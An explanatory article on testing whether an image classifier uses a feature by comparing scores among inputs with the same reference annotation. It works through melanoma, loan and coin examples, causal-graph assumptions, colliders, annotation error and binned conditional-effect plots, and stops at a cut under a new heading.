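# Testing whether a classifier uses a feature by conditioning on the reference annotation

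## Why a feature can track a classifier's score without being used

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers supply many examples with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are close to the correct ones. Given a new photograph of a skin lesion, such a network returns a score, perhaps 0.83 for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A clinic can choose a threshold and treat every lesion that scores above it as suspicious. The classifier's output, written Ŷ, is the score before anyone applies a threshold.

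The reference annotation, Y, is the label that people or a trusted measurement assigned to an input, and it serves as the correct answer when checking a classifier. It can be a category, such as "melanoma" or "benign", or a number, such as a score on an intelligence test. A measured feature, X, is any interpretable quantity that can be computed from the input or that was recorded with it. Examples include a lesion's darkness or symmetry, a patient's age, and how much a patient's head moved inside a brain scanner.

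A classifier uses a feature if changing that feature, while keeping the rest of the input the same, would change the score. The raw association, which is how closely the feature and the score rise and fall together across all inputs, is poor evidence of use because both may follow the correct answer. For example, if melanomas are usually darker than benign lesions, any classifier that can detect melanoma will on average give dark lesions higher scores, whatever features it uses.

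A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. Here the confounder is the correct answer. To control for it, we compare only inputs with the same reference annotation, melanomas with melanomas and benign lesions with benign lesions. If X and Ŷ are still related within those groups, the relation is called a conditional dependence.

### Two classifiers and a thousand lesions

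An example with invented numbers shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose there are 500 melanomas and 500 benign lesions, and 80% of the melanomas but 20% of the benign lesions are dark. Classifier A's score does not depend on darkness, while classifier B's depends on it slightly.

| Lesions | Number | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark melanomas | 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
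| Light melanomas | 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Dark benign lesions | 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Light benign lesions | 400 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Ignoring diagnosis, A's scores average (400 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.10) / 500 = 0.74 for the 500 dark lesions and 0.26 for the 500 light ones. The raw gap is 0.48, even though the feature plays no part in the score. Within each diagnosis the gap is zero, because A gives every melanoma 0.90 and every benign lesion 0.10.

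Classifier B's scores average 0.772 for dark lesions and 0.228 for light ones, a raw gap of 0.544. Within each diagnosis, the gap is 0.10. The two classifiers' raw gaps are similar (0.48 and 0.544), but the gaps within a diagnosis clearly distinguish them.

A short calculation shows where the raw gap comes from. Four in five dark lesions are melanomas, against one in five light lesions, a difference of 0.6. When the gap within a diagnosis is the same for both diagnoses, as it is here,

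raw gap = gap within a diagnosis + 0.6 × (melanoma score − benign score at equal darkness).

For A this gives 0 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, and for B, 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.544. Most of B's raw gap therefore comes from its ability to tell melanomas from benign lesions, not from darkness.

Ranking classifiers by raw association can therefore place one whose score doesn't vary with darkness within each diagnosis above one whose score does. A perfect classifier, which gives 1 to every melanoma and 0 to every benign lesion, has a raw gap of 0.60, the largest so far. A mediocre classifier that scores dark and light melanomas 0.70 and 0.60, and dark and light benign lesions 0.40 and 0.30, has a raw gap of only 0.28, even though darkness changes its score by the same amount as B's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the same problem in lending. A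 rule that forbids any raw association between a lender's decisions and group membership would forbid even a perfect prediction of who will default, whenever default rates differ between groups.

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not distinguish A from B either, because both classify all thousand lesions correctly. But a cautious clinic might set the threshold at 0.15 to miss as few cancers as possible. B would then flag all 100 dark benign lesions and none of the 400 light ones, while A would flag no benign lesions. This is a good reason to audit the score itself, since one threshold can hide a dependence that another would reveal.

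(In the example nothing but darkness varies within a diagnosis. Among real melanomas, dark lesions might also be larger, and whether a gap of 0.10 then belongs to darkness or to size depends on causal assumptions that the arithmetic cannot supply.)

This confusion still arises in audits of current models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) discusses MA-MONET, a 2024 auditing method that uses an image-text model to label test images with visual concepts, then correlates those labels with the audited model's outputs. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and does not use an irrelevant mark that often accompanies pneumonia in the dataset, the correlation will still be strong. The audit will report the mark as important, although adding or removing it would not change the model's output. This example is hypothetical,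 but it has the same structure as classifier A. *Visual concept ranking* addresses the problem by examining the model's internals. Auditors who have the annotations can instead compare inputs with the same annotation, which takes less work.

### Where the comparison came from

A classifier that separates red circles from green squares by shape alone still produces output that correlates strongly with colour. *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (2019) used this example to illustrate confounding. Christian Reimers and Joachim Denzler, computer-vision researchers in Jena, wrote it with Jakob Runge of the German Aerospace Center, and they took their method from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. They drew sampling, training and prediction as one causal diagram, in which the correct label influences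 both the feature and the output, and asked whether the feature also influences the output. Holding the label fixed removes the correlation that the label creates. They had climate science in mind, where a single reading in a grid of sea surface temperatures rarely matters much but the mean or variance of the whole grid may. A saliency map, which marks the influential parts of one input, cannot show a variance. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by the same three researchers, applied the method to photographs of everyday objects, birds and skin lesions. The Jena group has since also worked with direct edits of the input, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025).

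Head motion distorts brain scans and can correlate with the diagnosis a model has to predict, so a model that seems to recognise autism may partly be measuring head motion. Similarly, a model that predicts intelligence may partly be measuring age. Tamas Spisak proposed a test for this problem in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) and published a revised version in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (2022). In the later paper, he explains that if the prediction target is associated with some variable, a model that makes no use of that variable can still produce outputs significantly associated with it. Spisak therefore tested the association given the target, which is the Jena condition, although the 2022 paper does not cite the Jena work. He uses "confounder" for the suspect variable, such as head motion,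 while Reimers and colleagues use it for the label.

In symbols, both ask whether Ŷ is independent of X given Y, which means

P(Ŷ, X | Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(X | Y).

Conditional independence means that once the annotation is known, the feature's value gives no further information about the output. This is a stronger condition than equal averages. Suppose that half of the dark melanomas scored 0.80 and half scored 1.00, while every light melanoma scored 0.90. Dark and light melanomas would have the same average score, but darkness would still give information about the score, so conditional independence would fail.

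Hardt, Price and Srebro defined this condition in 2016, before it was used to audit features. They proposed it as a fairness criterion called "equalized odds", with a protected attribute such as race or gender in place of X. Their definition covers continuous scores as well as yes-or-no decisions, and they noted that if a score satisfies it, every decision made by applying a single threshold to that score does too. But satisfying the condition at one threshold does not mean the scores satisfy it. For example, classifier B's decisions at a threshold of 0.5 satisfy the condition, but its scores do not. Later work used the same condition to study what a model relies on rather than whom it treats unfairly, and Spisak added a purpose-built statistical test.

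### Who needs such an audit, and what data it takes

With older programs for classifying skin lesions, there was hardly any question about which features they used. According to *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025), early work often relied on handcrafted features that reflected dermatologists' guidelines, so developers knew which features went into their programs. Deep learning has since become the dominant approach, and a deep network selects its own features during training.

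Doctors and patients may therefore ask whether a classifier uses a feature either because they hope it does or because they fear it does. For example, dermatologists use the ABCD rule, which scores a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) examines whether modern classifiers still respond to these properties. A feature can also be a cause for concern. Many benign lesions in one large public image archive were photographed next to colourful patches, and a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. The comparison within each annotation is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to judge whether a dependence is desirable.

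Researchers call reliance on such an accidental cue a shortcut, and they have found many in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects earlier findings on shortcuts involving surgical skin markings in photographs of lesions, chest drains and laterality markers in X-rays, the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner. A model that relies on such cues may do well at the hospital that supplied its training data but badly at others. Developers also have to consider regulation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) cites the EU AI Act, guidance from the World Health Organization and oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration, all of which stress robustness, fairness and transparency. The method can also be used outside medicine, and Penzel, Kierdorf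 and colleagues applied conditional independence tests to models of crops.

The auditor needs only the feature, the reference annotation and the classifier's output for each input in an evaluation set, preferably one not used in training. The feature may be continuous or discrete, and it need not come from the image; it could be the age in a patient's file. The auditor does not need the weights, gradients or training data, and does not have to retrain anything. A hospital could therefore audit a commercial product that returns only scores, provided the hospital has diagnoses for its own patients. Reimers and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that the method can also be applied to classifiers that are not neural networks, although their experiments there cover only neural networks.

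Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" when it depends only on the joint distribution of these three quantities. They value such criteria because the formula behind a credit score is often secret. But they also proved that quite different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution, in which case no oblivious test can tell them apart.

The auditor has to name the feature beforehand, which can be harder than it sounds. The method tests candidate features but doesn't propose them, which Reimers and colleagues list as a drawback. Candidates sometimes come from expertise, as with the ABCD rule, and sometimes from a saliency map that suggests a region whose properties are worth measuring. But the method will miss a shortcut that nobody thought to measure, and shortcuts can be mundane. In one of Spisak's brain-imaging datasets, the shortcut was the period in which the scan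 took place.

The feature also has to vary among inputs with the same annotation. In the melanoma example, the 100 light melanomas and 100 dark benign lesions make the comparison possible. If every melanoma were dark and every benign lesion light, there would be nothing to compare within either diagnosis, and A and B would look the same. The example of red circles and green squares, taken literally, has this problem. It illustrates well why the raw association misleads, but if every circle is exactly the same red, conditioning on the label cannot reveal whether the classifier uses colour. An auditor would need some green circles, or at least some variation in the red.

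## When holding the annotation fixed isolates the feature, and when it does not

Suppose an audited network gives dark melanomas higher scores than light ones. Whether this shows that the network uses darkness depends on how the images, annotations and network were produced, because a network that doesn't use darkness can give the same scores.

### The causal graph and the derivation

Reimers and colleagues describe these origins with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. Their graph has six variables and these arrows:

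- Y → X, and Y → the other features. What a picture shows determines what it looks like, so a melanoma tends to have the colours and shape of a melanoma.
- Y → training set. Developers collect labelled examples of each class.
- Training set → weights. The training procedure computes the weights from the examples.
- Weights → Ŷ, and other features → Ŷ. The network computes its score from its weights and from something in the picture.

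The open question is whether there is also an arrow X → Ŷ. (Strictly, Y in this graph stands for the distribution of pictures with a given label. One new patient's diagnosis obviously has no effect on a training set that somebody collected years earlier.)

To answer the question, they use the common cause principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two variables are statistically dependent, then either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. For the feature and the output, that leaves three explanations:

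1. The output causes the feature. This is impossible, because the lesion already had its colour when the network computed the score.
2. A third variable causes both. In the graph, only Y has arrows leading to both X and Ŷ.
3. The feature causes the output.

Holding the annotation fixed rules out the second explanation, because a Y that doesn't vary can't make X and Ŷ vary together. If X and Ŷ are still dependent, the feature must cause the output.

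Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, reaches the same result by tracing every indirect route between the feature and the output:

X ← Y → other features → Ŷ

X ← Y → training set → weights → Ŷ

Both routes pass through Y, so holding Y fixed blocks both. In an audit of one finished network, the route through the weights creates no association anyway, because the weights are the same for every input. The argument doesn't depend on the details of training. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, so its graph needs no separate variable for the weights, but every indirect route still passes through Y.

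The argument requires the audited images and the training images to be separate samples. If an image was in the training set, its darkness may have influenced the weights and, through them, its own score, by a route that doesn't pass through Y.

### What the derivation assumes

Holding a variable fixed blocks a route if the variable is a common cause or an intermediate step on that route. Two standard assumptions connect the arrows to statistical independence. The *Markov* assumption is that two variables are independent if every route between them is blocked. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that two variables are independent only if every route between them is blocked. Reimers and colleagues adopt both in the 2019 paper.

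If the classifier doesn't use X, holding Y fixed blocks every path between X and Ŷ, and the Markov assumption then implies that X and Ŷ are independent given Y. A remaining dependence therefore implies an arrow from X to Ŷ. Concluding from independence that there is no arrow also requires faithfulness. "The network uses darkness" thus rests on fewer assumptions than "the network does not use darkness", which is also harder to establish because a weak dependence is difficult to detect in a finite sample.

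Both conclusions require the graph to be right, and in particular that X and the other features have no common cause except Y. The 2019 paper builds this into its definition of "other features", which are all those independent of X given the label. But suppose that large melanomas tend to have ragged borders, and a network uses only the border. When X is size, the border isn't one of the "other features", because it is related to size among melanomas, so the graph omits it. The network's score will depend on size within the diagnosis, and under the derivation, this implies an arrow from size to the score.

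Reimers acknowledges this problem with the example of an object's height and volume. If a classifier uses volume, an audit of height will come out positive, because tall objects usually have more volume. He replies that this may be what the auditor wants, since making an object taller normally also increases its volume. An auditor who does want to separate the two can replace height h with the part of it that volume v doesn't predict:

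h − E(h | v),

where E(h | v) is the average height of objects with volume v. He notes that this requires the relation between height and volume to be the same in every class. Even then it removes only the average relation. If heights vary more among bulky objects than among small ones, a large residual still suggests a bulky object, and a sensitive test could pick that up.

He also argues that X and the other features have no hidden common cause. His example is a single pixel, whose red value can change without changing its green value. This shows that neither value causes the other, but it doesn't rule out a common cause such as brighter light, which raises both values whatever the photograph shows.

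Later work from Jena doesn't make this assumption. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) allow the properties of an image to cause one another or to correlate spuriously. They cite a theorem that observational data almost never suffice to determine the effect of an intervention, and instead change the images directly. Reimers and colleagues rely on the causal graph to draw a causal conclusion from observations, so their conclusion depends on the graph being correct.

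### Features that carry the same information

Even if every assumption holds, the method identifies a feature only up to invertible transformations, meaning conversions that can be undone. If a classifier computes some function of x³, for example, it is equally correct to say that it uses x³ or that it uses x, because each can be calculated from the other. Reimers and colleagues give exp(x) as another example, and they think no method should have to choose between such versions. In the same sense, the diameter and area of circular lesions are the same feature.

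A feature that contains a used feature will also show a dependence. If a network uses only colour, an audit that treats colour and size as one feature will be positive. That result is correct for the combined feature, but it does not show that the network uses size.

### Dependence on a feature that the classifier ignores

The derivation fails if the arrows point from the features to the annotation. Let A and B be independent fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The annotation is 1 if at least one coin shows heads, and the classifier uses only A.

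| A | B | Annotation Y | Score Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely. Among the three positive rows, the mean score is 0.5 when B = 1 and 1 when B = 0. An auditor would find a strong conditional dependence on B, although the classifier does not use B. The dependence arises because a positive case with B = 0 must have A = 1, so B carries information about A within the positive class.

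Here Y is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Holding a collider fixed can create an association between its causes. The raw association gives the right answer in this example, because across all four rows the mean score is 0.5 for every value of B.

This could happen with skin lesions if the annotation records somebody's judgement of the picture. Suppose annotators mark a lesion as suspicious when it is asymmetric or has many colours, and a network uses only asymmetry. Every suspicious lesion with few colours is then asymmetric and gets a high score. The audit will suggest that the network lowers its score in response to many colours.

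Even if the disease does cause the features, the annotation may be an incomplete record of the disease. Suppose the positive class includes small lesions of severity grade 2 and large lesions of grade 3. The classifier uses only the border and gives scores of 0.6 at grade 2 and 0.9 at grade 3. Among the positives, large lesions then score 0.3 higher than small ones, although the classifier ignores size. This happens because severity affects both size and border, and holding the annotation fixed only partly fixes severity. The same thing happens if an auditor sorts a continuous annotation, such as an intelligence score, into a few broad bands.

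Errors in the annotation have a similar effect, and it can be surprisingly large. Take classifier A from the melanoma example, which gives every melanoma 0.90 and every benign lesion 0.10 whatever its darkness. Suppose that 10% of the diagnoses on file are wrong, in both directions and regardless of darkness. The 500 lesions on file as melanomas now consist of 450 melanomas and 50 benign lesions:

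| On file as melanoma | True melanomas | Benign lesions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 360 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Light | 90 | 40 | 0.65 |

The gap is about 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 gap that correct diagnoses give for classifier B, which does use darkness. Lesions recorded as melanomas are more often misdiagnosed when they are light, and the classifier correctly gives those misdiagnosed lesions low scores. It therefore does worse on the audit because it is more accurate than the reference diagnoses.

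Features can also share a cause that has nothing to do with the disease. If one clinic's camera makes lesions look both darker and sharper at the edges, a network that uses only edges will score dark lesions differently from light ones within each diagnosis. Reimers expects few such false positives in high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, because they contain many unrelated features. But features in a photograph also share lighting, camera, magnification and body site. In the 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues point out that altering a lesion's symmetry also alters its area, mean colour and border length. They say this to show how hard symmetry is to edit, but it also gives some reason to doubt that symmetry varies independently of the other features.

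### Use without dependence

The opposite error occurs when faithfulness fails. Suppose a network adds 0.1 to the score if either the lesion or the surrounding skin is dark and the other is light, and subtracts 0.1 if they match. Suppose also that, within each diagnosis, half the lesions are dark, half the patients have dark skin, and the two are unrelated. Dark lesions then gain 0.1 half the time and lose 0.1 half the time, and so do light lesions. The scores of the two groups have the same distribution, so no test of lesion darkness alone can find a dependence, although changing a lesion from light to dark would always raise or lower the score by 0.2.

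This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), where the result depends on whether exactly one of two things is true. In the 2019 paper, Reimers and colleagues list XOR among the simple situations that violate their assumptions, along with trivial functions and effects that cancel out.

Effects can cancel when a classifier uses two related features in opposite directions. Suppose darkness adds 0.10 to the score and large size subtracts 0.20, and that within a diagnosis 70% of dark lesions are large but only 20% of light ones. The average gap between dark and light lesions is

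0.10 − 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.

A comparison of averages would miss the use of darkness, though a test of full conditional independence could still find it.

Approximate cancellation is enough to hide an effect in a modest sample. The usual defence of faithfulness is reasonable only for exact cancellation, which is unlikely to happen by accident because it requires numbers to match precisely. Numbers may also match by design, for example if developers adjusted the score until the dependence disappeared.

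High accuracy can also hide a classifier's use of a feature. In the two-coin example, a new classifier that reads both coins and correctly computes "A or B" gives a score that always equals the annotation. Among inputs with the same annotation, the score doesn't vary, so it shows no dependence on either coin, though the classifier uses both. The test is therefore wrong about B for both this classifier and the earlier one, which appears to use B but ignores it. Real networks rarely give exactly the same score to every melanoma, which is another reason to audit scores before anyone applies a threshold.

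### Finer annotations, further variables and sensitivity analysis

If the annotation is too coarse, the auditor can refine it. In the severity example, this means comparing grade 2 lesions only with one another, and grade 3 lesions only with one another. This removes the false positive but doesn't show whether the classifier uses size, because every grade 3 lesion in the example is large and every grade 2 lesion is small, so no grade contains both large and small lesions to compare.

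Holding the grade fixed works better when each grade includes both large and small lesions. Suppose there are 100 lesions of each grade, and 80 of the grade 3 lesions are large but only 20 of the grade 2 lesions are. Large lesions then average 0.84 and small ones 0.66, a gap of 0.18 in the mixed positive class. Within each grade the gap is zero, and this time the auditor can measure it by comparing large and small lesions.

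One can also measure the suspected alternative and hold it fixed along with the annotation. For the network that reads only borders, lesions with the same diagnosis and the same border get the same score whatever their size. For the network that reads contrast, holding skin tone fixed reveals that it uses darkness, which raises the score by 0.2 on light skin and lowers it by 0.2 on dark skin. In the coin example, holding A fixed removes the false dependence on B.

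An auditor can't just add every available variable, though. If the network uses darkness through overall image contrast, holding contrast fixed will hide that use. An added variable may also be another collider, and each addition leaves fewer comparable inputs in each group. The auditor has to choose the variables based on knowledge of how the data arose, because the same scores can be consistent with several graphs.

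When the auditor can't measure an alternative cause of a gap, they can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how large that cause would have to be to produce the gap. Suppose an audit finds a gap of 0.10 between dark and light melanomas, and annotation error might be the cause. In the melanoma example, a classifier that ignores darkness shows a gap of 0.03 if 1% of diagnoses are wrong and 0.11 if 4% are, so an error rate a little under 4% would explain the whole finding. That explanation would be weak if biopsies had confirmed nearly all the diagnoses, but quite plausible if the diagnoses came from a quick look at each photograph.

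A similar calculation works for an unmeasured common cause. If some unrecorded property of the photograph raises the score by the same amount for dark and light lesions, the gap it produces is

(its share among dark lesions − its share among light lesions) × its effect on the score.

If the property raises the score by 0.2, it would have to be 50 percentage points more common in pictures of dark melanomas than in pictures of light ones to produce a gap of 0.10 among melanomas. An auditor who finds that difference implausible has some reason to trust the result. These calculations can't prove that the classifier uses the feature, but they show how strong the confounding would have to be, which people who know the data can judge.

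### Two loan scores that no such test can tell apart

Equalized odds is the fairness version of the condition. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues use two scenarios to prove their result about the limits of oblivious criteria like this one. In both, X is group membership, 1 for half the people and −1 for the other half. Y is also 1 or −1, and for a loan, 1 could mean that the person repays.

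In Scenario I, group membership X is directly associated with repayment Y, and the two are equal for about 88% of people. The lender also observes financial activity F, which is Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The most accurate score is X + F, which uses group membership directly and, in the authors' view, seems in a sense to be profiling.

In Scenario II, the groups differ in wealth W, and repayment depends only on wealth, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2W)). Wealth in each group is a mixture of two normal distributions. About 88% of the weight is on a distribution centred at 2 for the group with X = 1 and at −2 for the other group, and the remaining 12% is on one centred at 0. The most accurate score is W itself, which does not use group membership.

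The two scenarios produce the same joint distribution of group, repayment and score. In both, people who repay have an average score of 2 in one group and 0 in the other. An oblivious criterion therefore can't distinguish the two scores, even though only one of their formulas includes group membership.

Hardt and colleagues also work out the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds in each scenario. It is F in Scenario I and W − X in Scenario II, where subtracting group membership cancels the difference in wealth.

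| Scenario | Score | Does the formula contain X? | Does the score depend on X given Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | X + F | Yes | Yes |
| I | F | No | No |
| II | W | No | Yes |
| II | W − X | Yes | No |

As a test of whether a score uses X, the condition gives the right answer for both scores in Scenario I and the wrong answer for both in Scenario II, where it classifies W as using X and W − X as not using it. The cancellation in W − X is deliberate, so the defence that exact cancellations are unlikely doesn't apply.

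More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Even access to all the features may not help, because wealth can equal group plus financial activity (W = X + F) for every person. As Hardt and colleagues say, one has to attach meaning to the features or make causal assumptions about them. The important difference here is that repayment determines financial activity in Scenario I, whereas wealth determines repayment in Scenario II.

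### Whether the label causes the features

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this difference into a general result. Ideally, we would check whether a classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature, meaning that its output would have been the same for every value of that feature, with everything the feature doesn't affect left unchanged. Nobody observes the same input with two values of the feature, so ordinary data can't confirm this directly. But an invariant classifier's outputs must show a statistical pattern, and which pattern depends on how the data arose.

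| How the data arose | What must hold if the classifier is invariant to X |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Ŷ is independent of X given Y |
| The features cause the label, and X and Y may share a common cause | Ŷ is independent of X, without holding Y fixed |
| The features cause the label, and X and Y are associated only because of how people selected the sample | Ŷ is independent of X given Y |

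Predicting a film reviewer's star rating from the review's text belongs in the first row, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, as a tumour shapes the look of a lesion. If X is the film's genre, the right comparison is among reviews with the same rating, which is the Jena condition.

Predicting how many readers will vote a product review "helpful" belongs in the second row, because readers vote after reading the text. Let X be whether the review is positive or negative. Both X and the rest of the text may influence the vote count, which makes it a collider like the annotation in the coin example. Holding the vote count fixed would create a relation between X and the rest of the text, so the raw association is the one to examine.

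The third row covers selected samples, such as a dataset that keeps only items with some combination of feature and label. It also requires the association between feature and label to be "purely spurious". This means that once we know X and the parts of the input that X doesn't affect, the remaining parts add no information about the label.

The result also connects two fairness criteria. If X is a protected attribute, the raw condition is called demographic parity, and the condition given Y is called equalized odds. The causal structure determines which of the two follows from counterfactual fairness.

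Veitch and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice by training language models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then editing the texts and checking whether the predictions changed. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they carried an irrelevant signal associated with the review score. The score causes the text, so the condition given Y is the right one. With the penalty for violating that condition, switching the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with at least 2.8% with the raw penalty. Strong raw penalties also reduced accuracy.

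The difference was larger in real reviews. The task was to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", and the feature was again whether the review was positive or negative. The product category influences the text, so the condition given Y is again the right one. Training with the raw penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. This shows that choosing the wrong condition can be worse than applying no penalty, although the evidence comes from training text classifiers, not from auditing image classifiers.

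Under the theorem, an invariant classifier must satisfy the matching condition, but a classifier that satisfies it need not be invariant, so an audit that finds no dependence doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature. The theorem also requires that the parts of the input that X doesn't affect have no further common cause with X. The camera example violates this assumption, which Veitch and colleagues call the main limitation of their paper.

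An auditor therefore has to know how each annotation was made. If a biopsy established that a lesion is a melanoma, the disease plausibly produced the colours and the shape, and comparing lesions with the same diagnosis is appropriate. If a dermatologist assigned the label by scoring the photograph with the ABCD rule, the visible features produced the annotation, and comparing lesions with the same label may itself create dependences.

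The answer can also differ between features in one dataset. Age may contribute to a disease, but the disease can't change a patient's age. Suppose that age and heavy sun exposure both raise the risk of melanoma, and that either is often enough by itself. Among patients with melanoma, the young will then have had heavy sun exposure more often than the old. The output of a network that uses only sun damage in the surrounding skin could therefore depend statistically on age within the diagnosis, even if age and sun exposure were unrelated in the population.

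## Plotting the output against the feature within each annotation

Once an auditor has good reason to compare inputs with the same annotation, the easiest way to see the result is a conditional-effect plot. It has the feature on the horizontal axis, the score on the vertical axis and one curve for each annotation. The height of the curve for annotation y is

m_y(x) = E[Ŷ | X = x, Y = y],

the average score of the inputs that have feature value x and annotation y. An audit of a melanoma classifier gives two curves, one for melanomas and one for benign lesions. If the average score doesn't vary with the feature within either diagnosis, both curves are flat.

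### A worked example with three bins

Suppose an auditor has scores for 300 positive and 300 negative inputs and sorts the inputs into bins with low, middle and high values of X.

| Bin of X | Positives | Their mean score | Negatives | Their mean score | Mean of all inputs | Mean with equal class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 0.70 | 180 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 90 | 0.78 | 90 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
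| High | 180 | 0.86 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The mean score over all inputs in the low bin is (30 × 0.70 + 180 × 0.12) / 210 = 0.20, because six in seven are negative. In the high bin, six in seven are positive, and the mean is 0.76. Within each class, the mean score rises much less between the two bins, by 0.16 for positives and 0.04 for negatives.

The raw curve mixes two changes:

raw mean at x = P(Y = 1 | X = x) × m₁(x) + P(Y = 0 | X = x) × m₀(x).

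As x increases, the class curves m₁ and m₀ change, and so do the shares of positives and negatives. The last column of the table weights each class by one half in every bin, which removes the effect of the changing shares. The resulting curve rises by only 0.10, from 0.41 to 0.51, so the other 0.46 of the raw rise comes from the changing mix of classes.

The mix of positives and negatives in each bin can even reverse the direction of the raw trend. If the low bin held 180 positives and 30 negatives, and the high bin 30 positives and 180 negatives, with the same mean scores as before, the raw mean would fall from 0.62 to 0.26 although the score rises within both classes.

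The two class curves can also be averaged with weights equal to the overall class shares. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, those weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the averaged curve would rise by about 0.05 instead of the 0.10 that equal weights give. If the causal graph of Reimers and colleagues is right, the curve weighted by class shares gives the mean score that would result if someone set X to x for every input. Textbooks on causal inference call this weighted average the adjustment formula. Any single curve loses information that the two class curves contain, so the auditor should always draw those as well.

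### Choosing a scale for the score

A score p between 0 and 1 can also be plotted on the log-odds, or logit, scale as ln(p / (1 − p)). Many two-class networks first compute a number on this scale and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1.

The squeezing hides effects near 0 and 1, which is called saturation. Suppose a feature adds 2.3 to the log-odds of every input. An input scored at 0.50 moves to 0.91, but one scored at 0.98 only moves to 0.998. A class of very confident scores therefore looks almost flat on the probability scale, even if the feature matters as much there as elsewhere. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states that when a model's log-odds are a sum of separate functions, one for each input variable, changing one variable from a to b changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the values of the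 others. The change in probability does depend on the other variables.

In the three-bin example, the score rises four times as much for the positives as for the negatives on the probability scale. If every input in a bin had that bin's mean score, the log-odds would rise by 0.97 for the positives and 0.33 for the negatives, a ratio of about three. So part of the difference between the classes comes from the scale.

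The probability scale is better for judging practical consequences, since a clinic sets its threshold on that scale and a move from 0.98 to 0.998 rarely changes a decision. Log-odds are better for testing whether the network responds to the feature at all, but a few extreme scores can dominate their average. For example, a score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, while 0.9999 has log-odds of 9.2. If a commercial product rounds its scores to 0.00 or 1.00, the log-odds are infinite and the auditor can't recover the original scores. Otherwise, the auditor should convert each score to log-odds before averaging, because converting the average probability gives a different result.

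### Bins, bands and gaps

Economists have long used plots of binned averages like these, which they call binscatters. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) works out their statistical properties. The usual method puts the bin edges at quantiles of the feature, so that each bin holds the same number of observations, and draws one dot at the mean of each bin. The resulting plot estimates a regression function, assuming that the function is constant within each bin. Kernel smoothing takes similar local averages, using a window that slides along the feature axis.

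Wide bins blur the shape of the curve, and narrow bins make it noisy. Cattaneo and colleagues criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins and derive a number of bins that balances blur against noise. Both classes also need the same bin edges, or the auditor will compare melanomas and benign lesions over different ranges of darkness. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) describes software with options for separate curves by group, common bins across groups and confidence bands.

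A simple way to put a band around each curve is to bootstrap. The auditor draws 300 positives at random from the 300 available, allowing repeats, and does the same for the negatives, then recomputes both curves. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each curve's heights in each bin form its band. If some patients contributed several photographs, the auditor should draw patients instead of photographs, because photographs of the same person tend to get similar scores.

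The band matters for the three-bin example. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 in every bin, a mean of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.15 / √30 = 0.027, and a mean of 180 scores has one of 0.011. In either class, the rise from the low bin to the high bin then has a standard error of about 0.03. The positives' rise of 0.16 is more than five times as large. The negatives' rise of 0.04 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.10, so their curve may well be flat. (A band drawn bin by bin also doesn't cover the whole curve with 95% confidence, because each bin is another chance to miss. Testing the dependence formally is a separate step.)

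Under the curves, the plot should show how many inputs of each class fall in each bin. A bin with one lesion gets a bootstrap band of zero width, which makes the least reliable point look the most precise. It helps to set a minimum count before looking at the scores and leave out every point below it. If there are no benign lesions in the darkest bin, the benign curve should stop before it. A smoother will often extend the curve into that bin, but the extension reflects the smoother's assumptions, not the classifier's behaviour. The equal-weight curve has to stop there too, since it needs a value from both classes.

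### Reading the shapes

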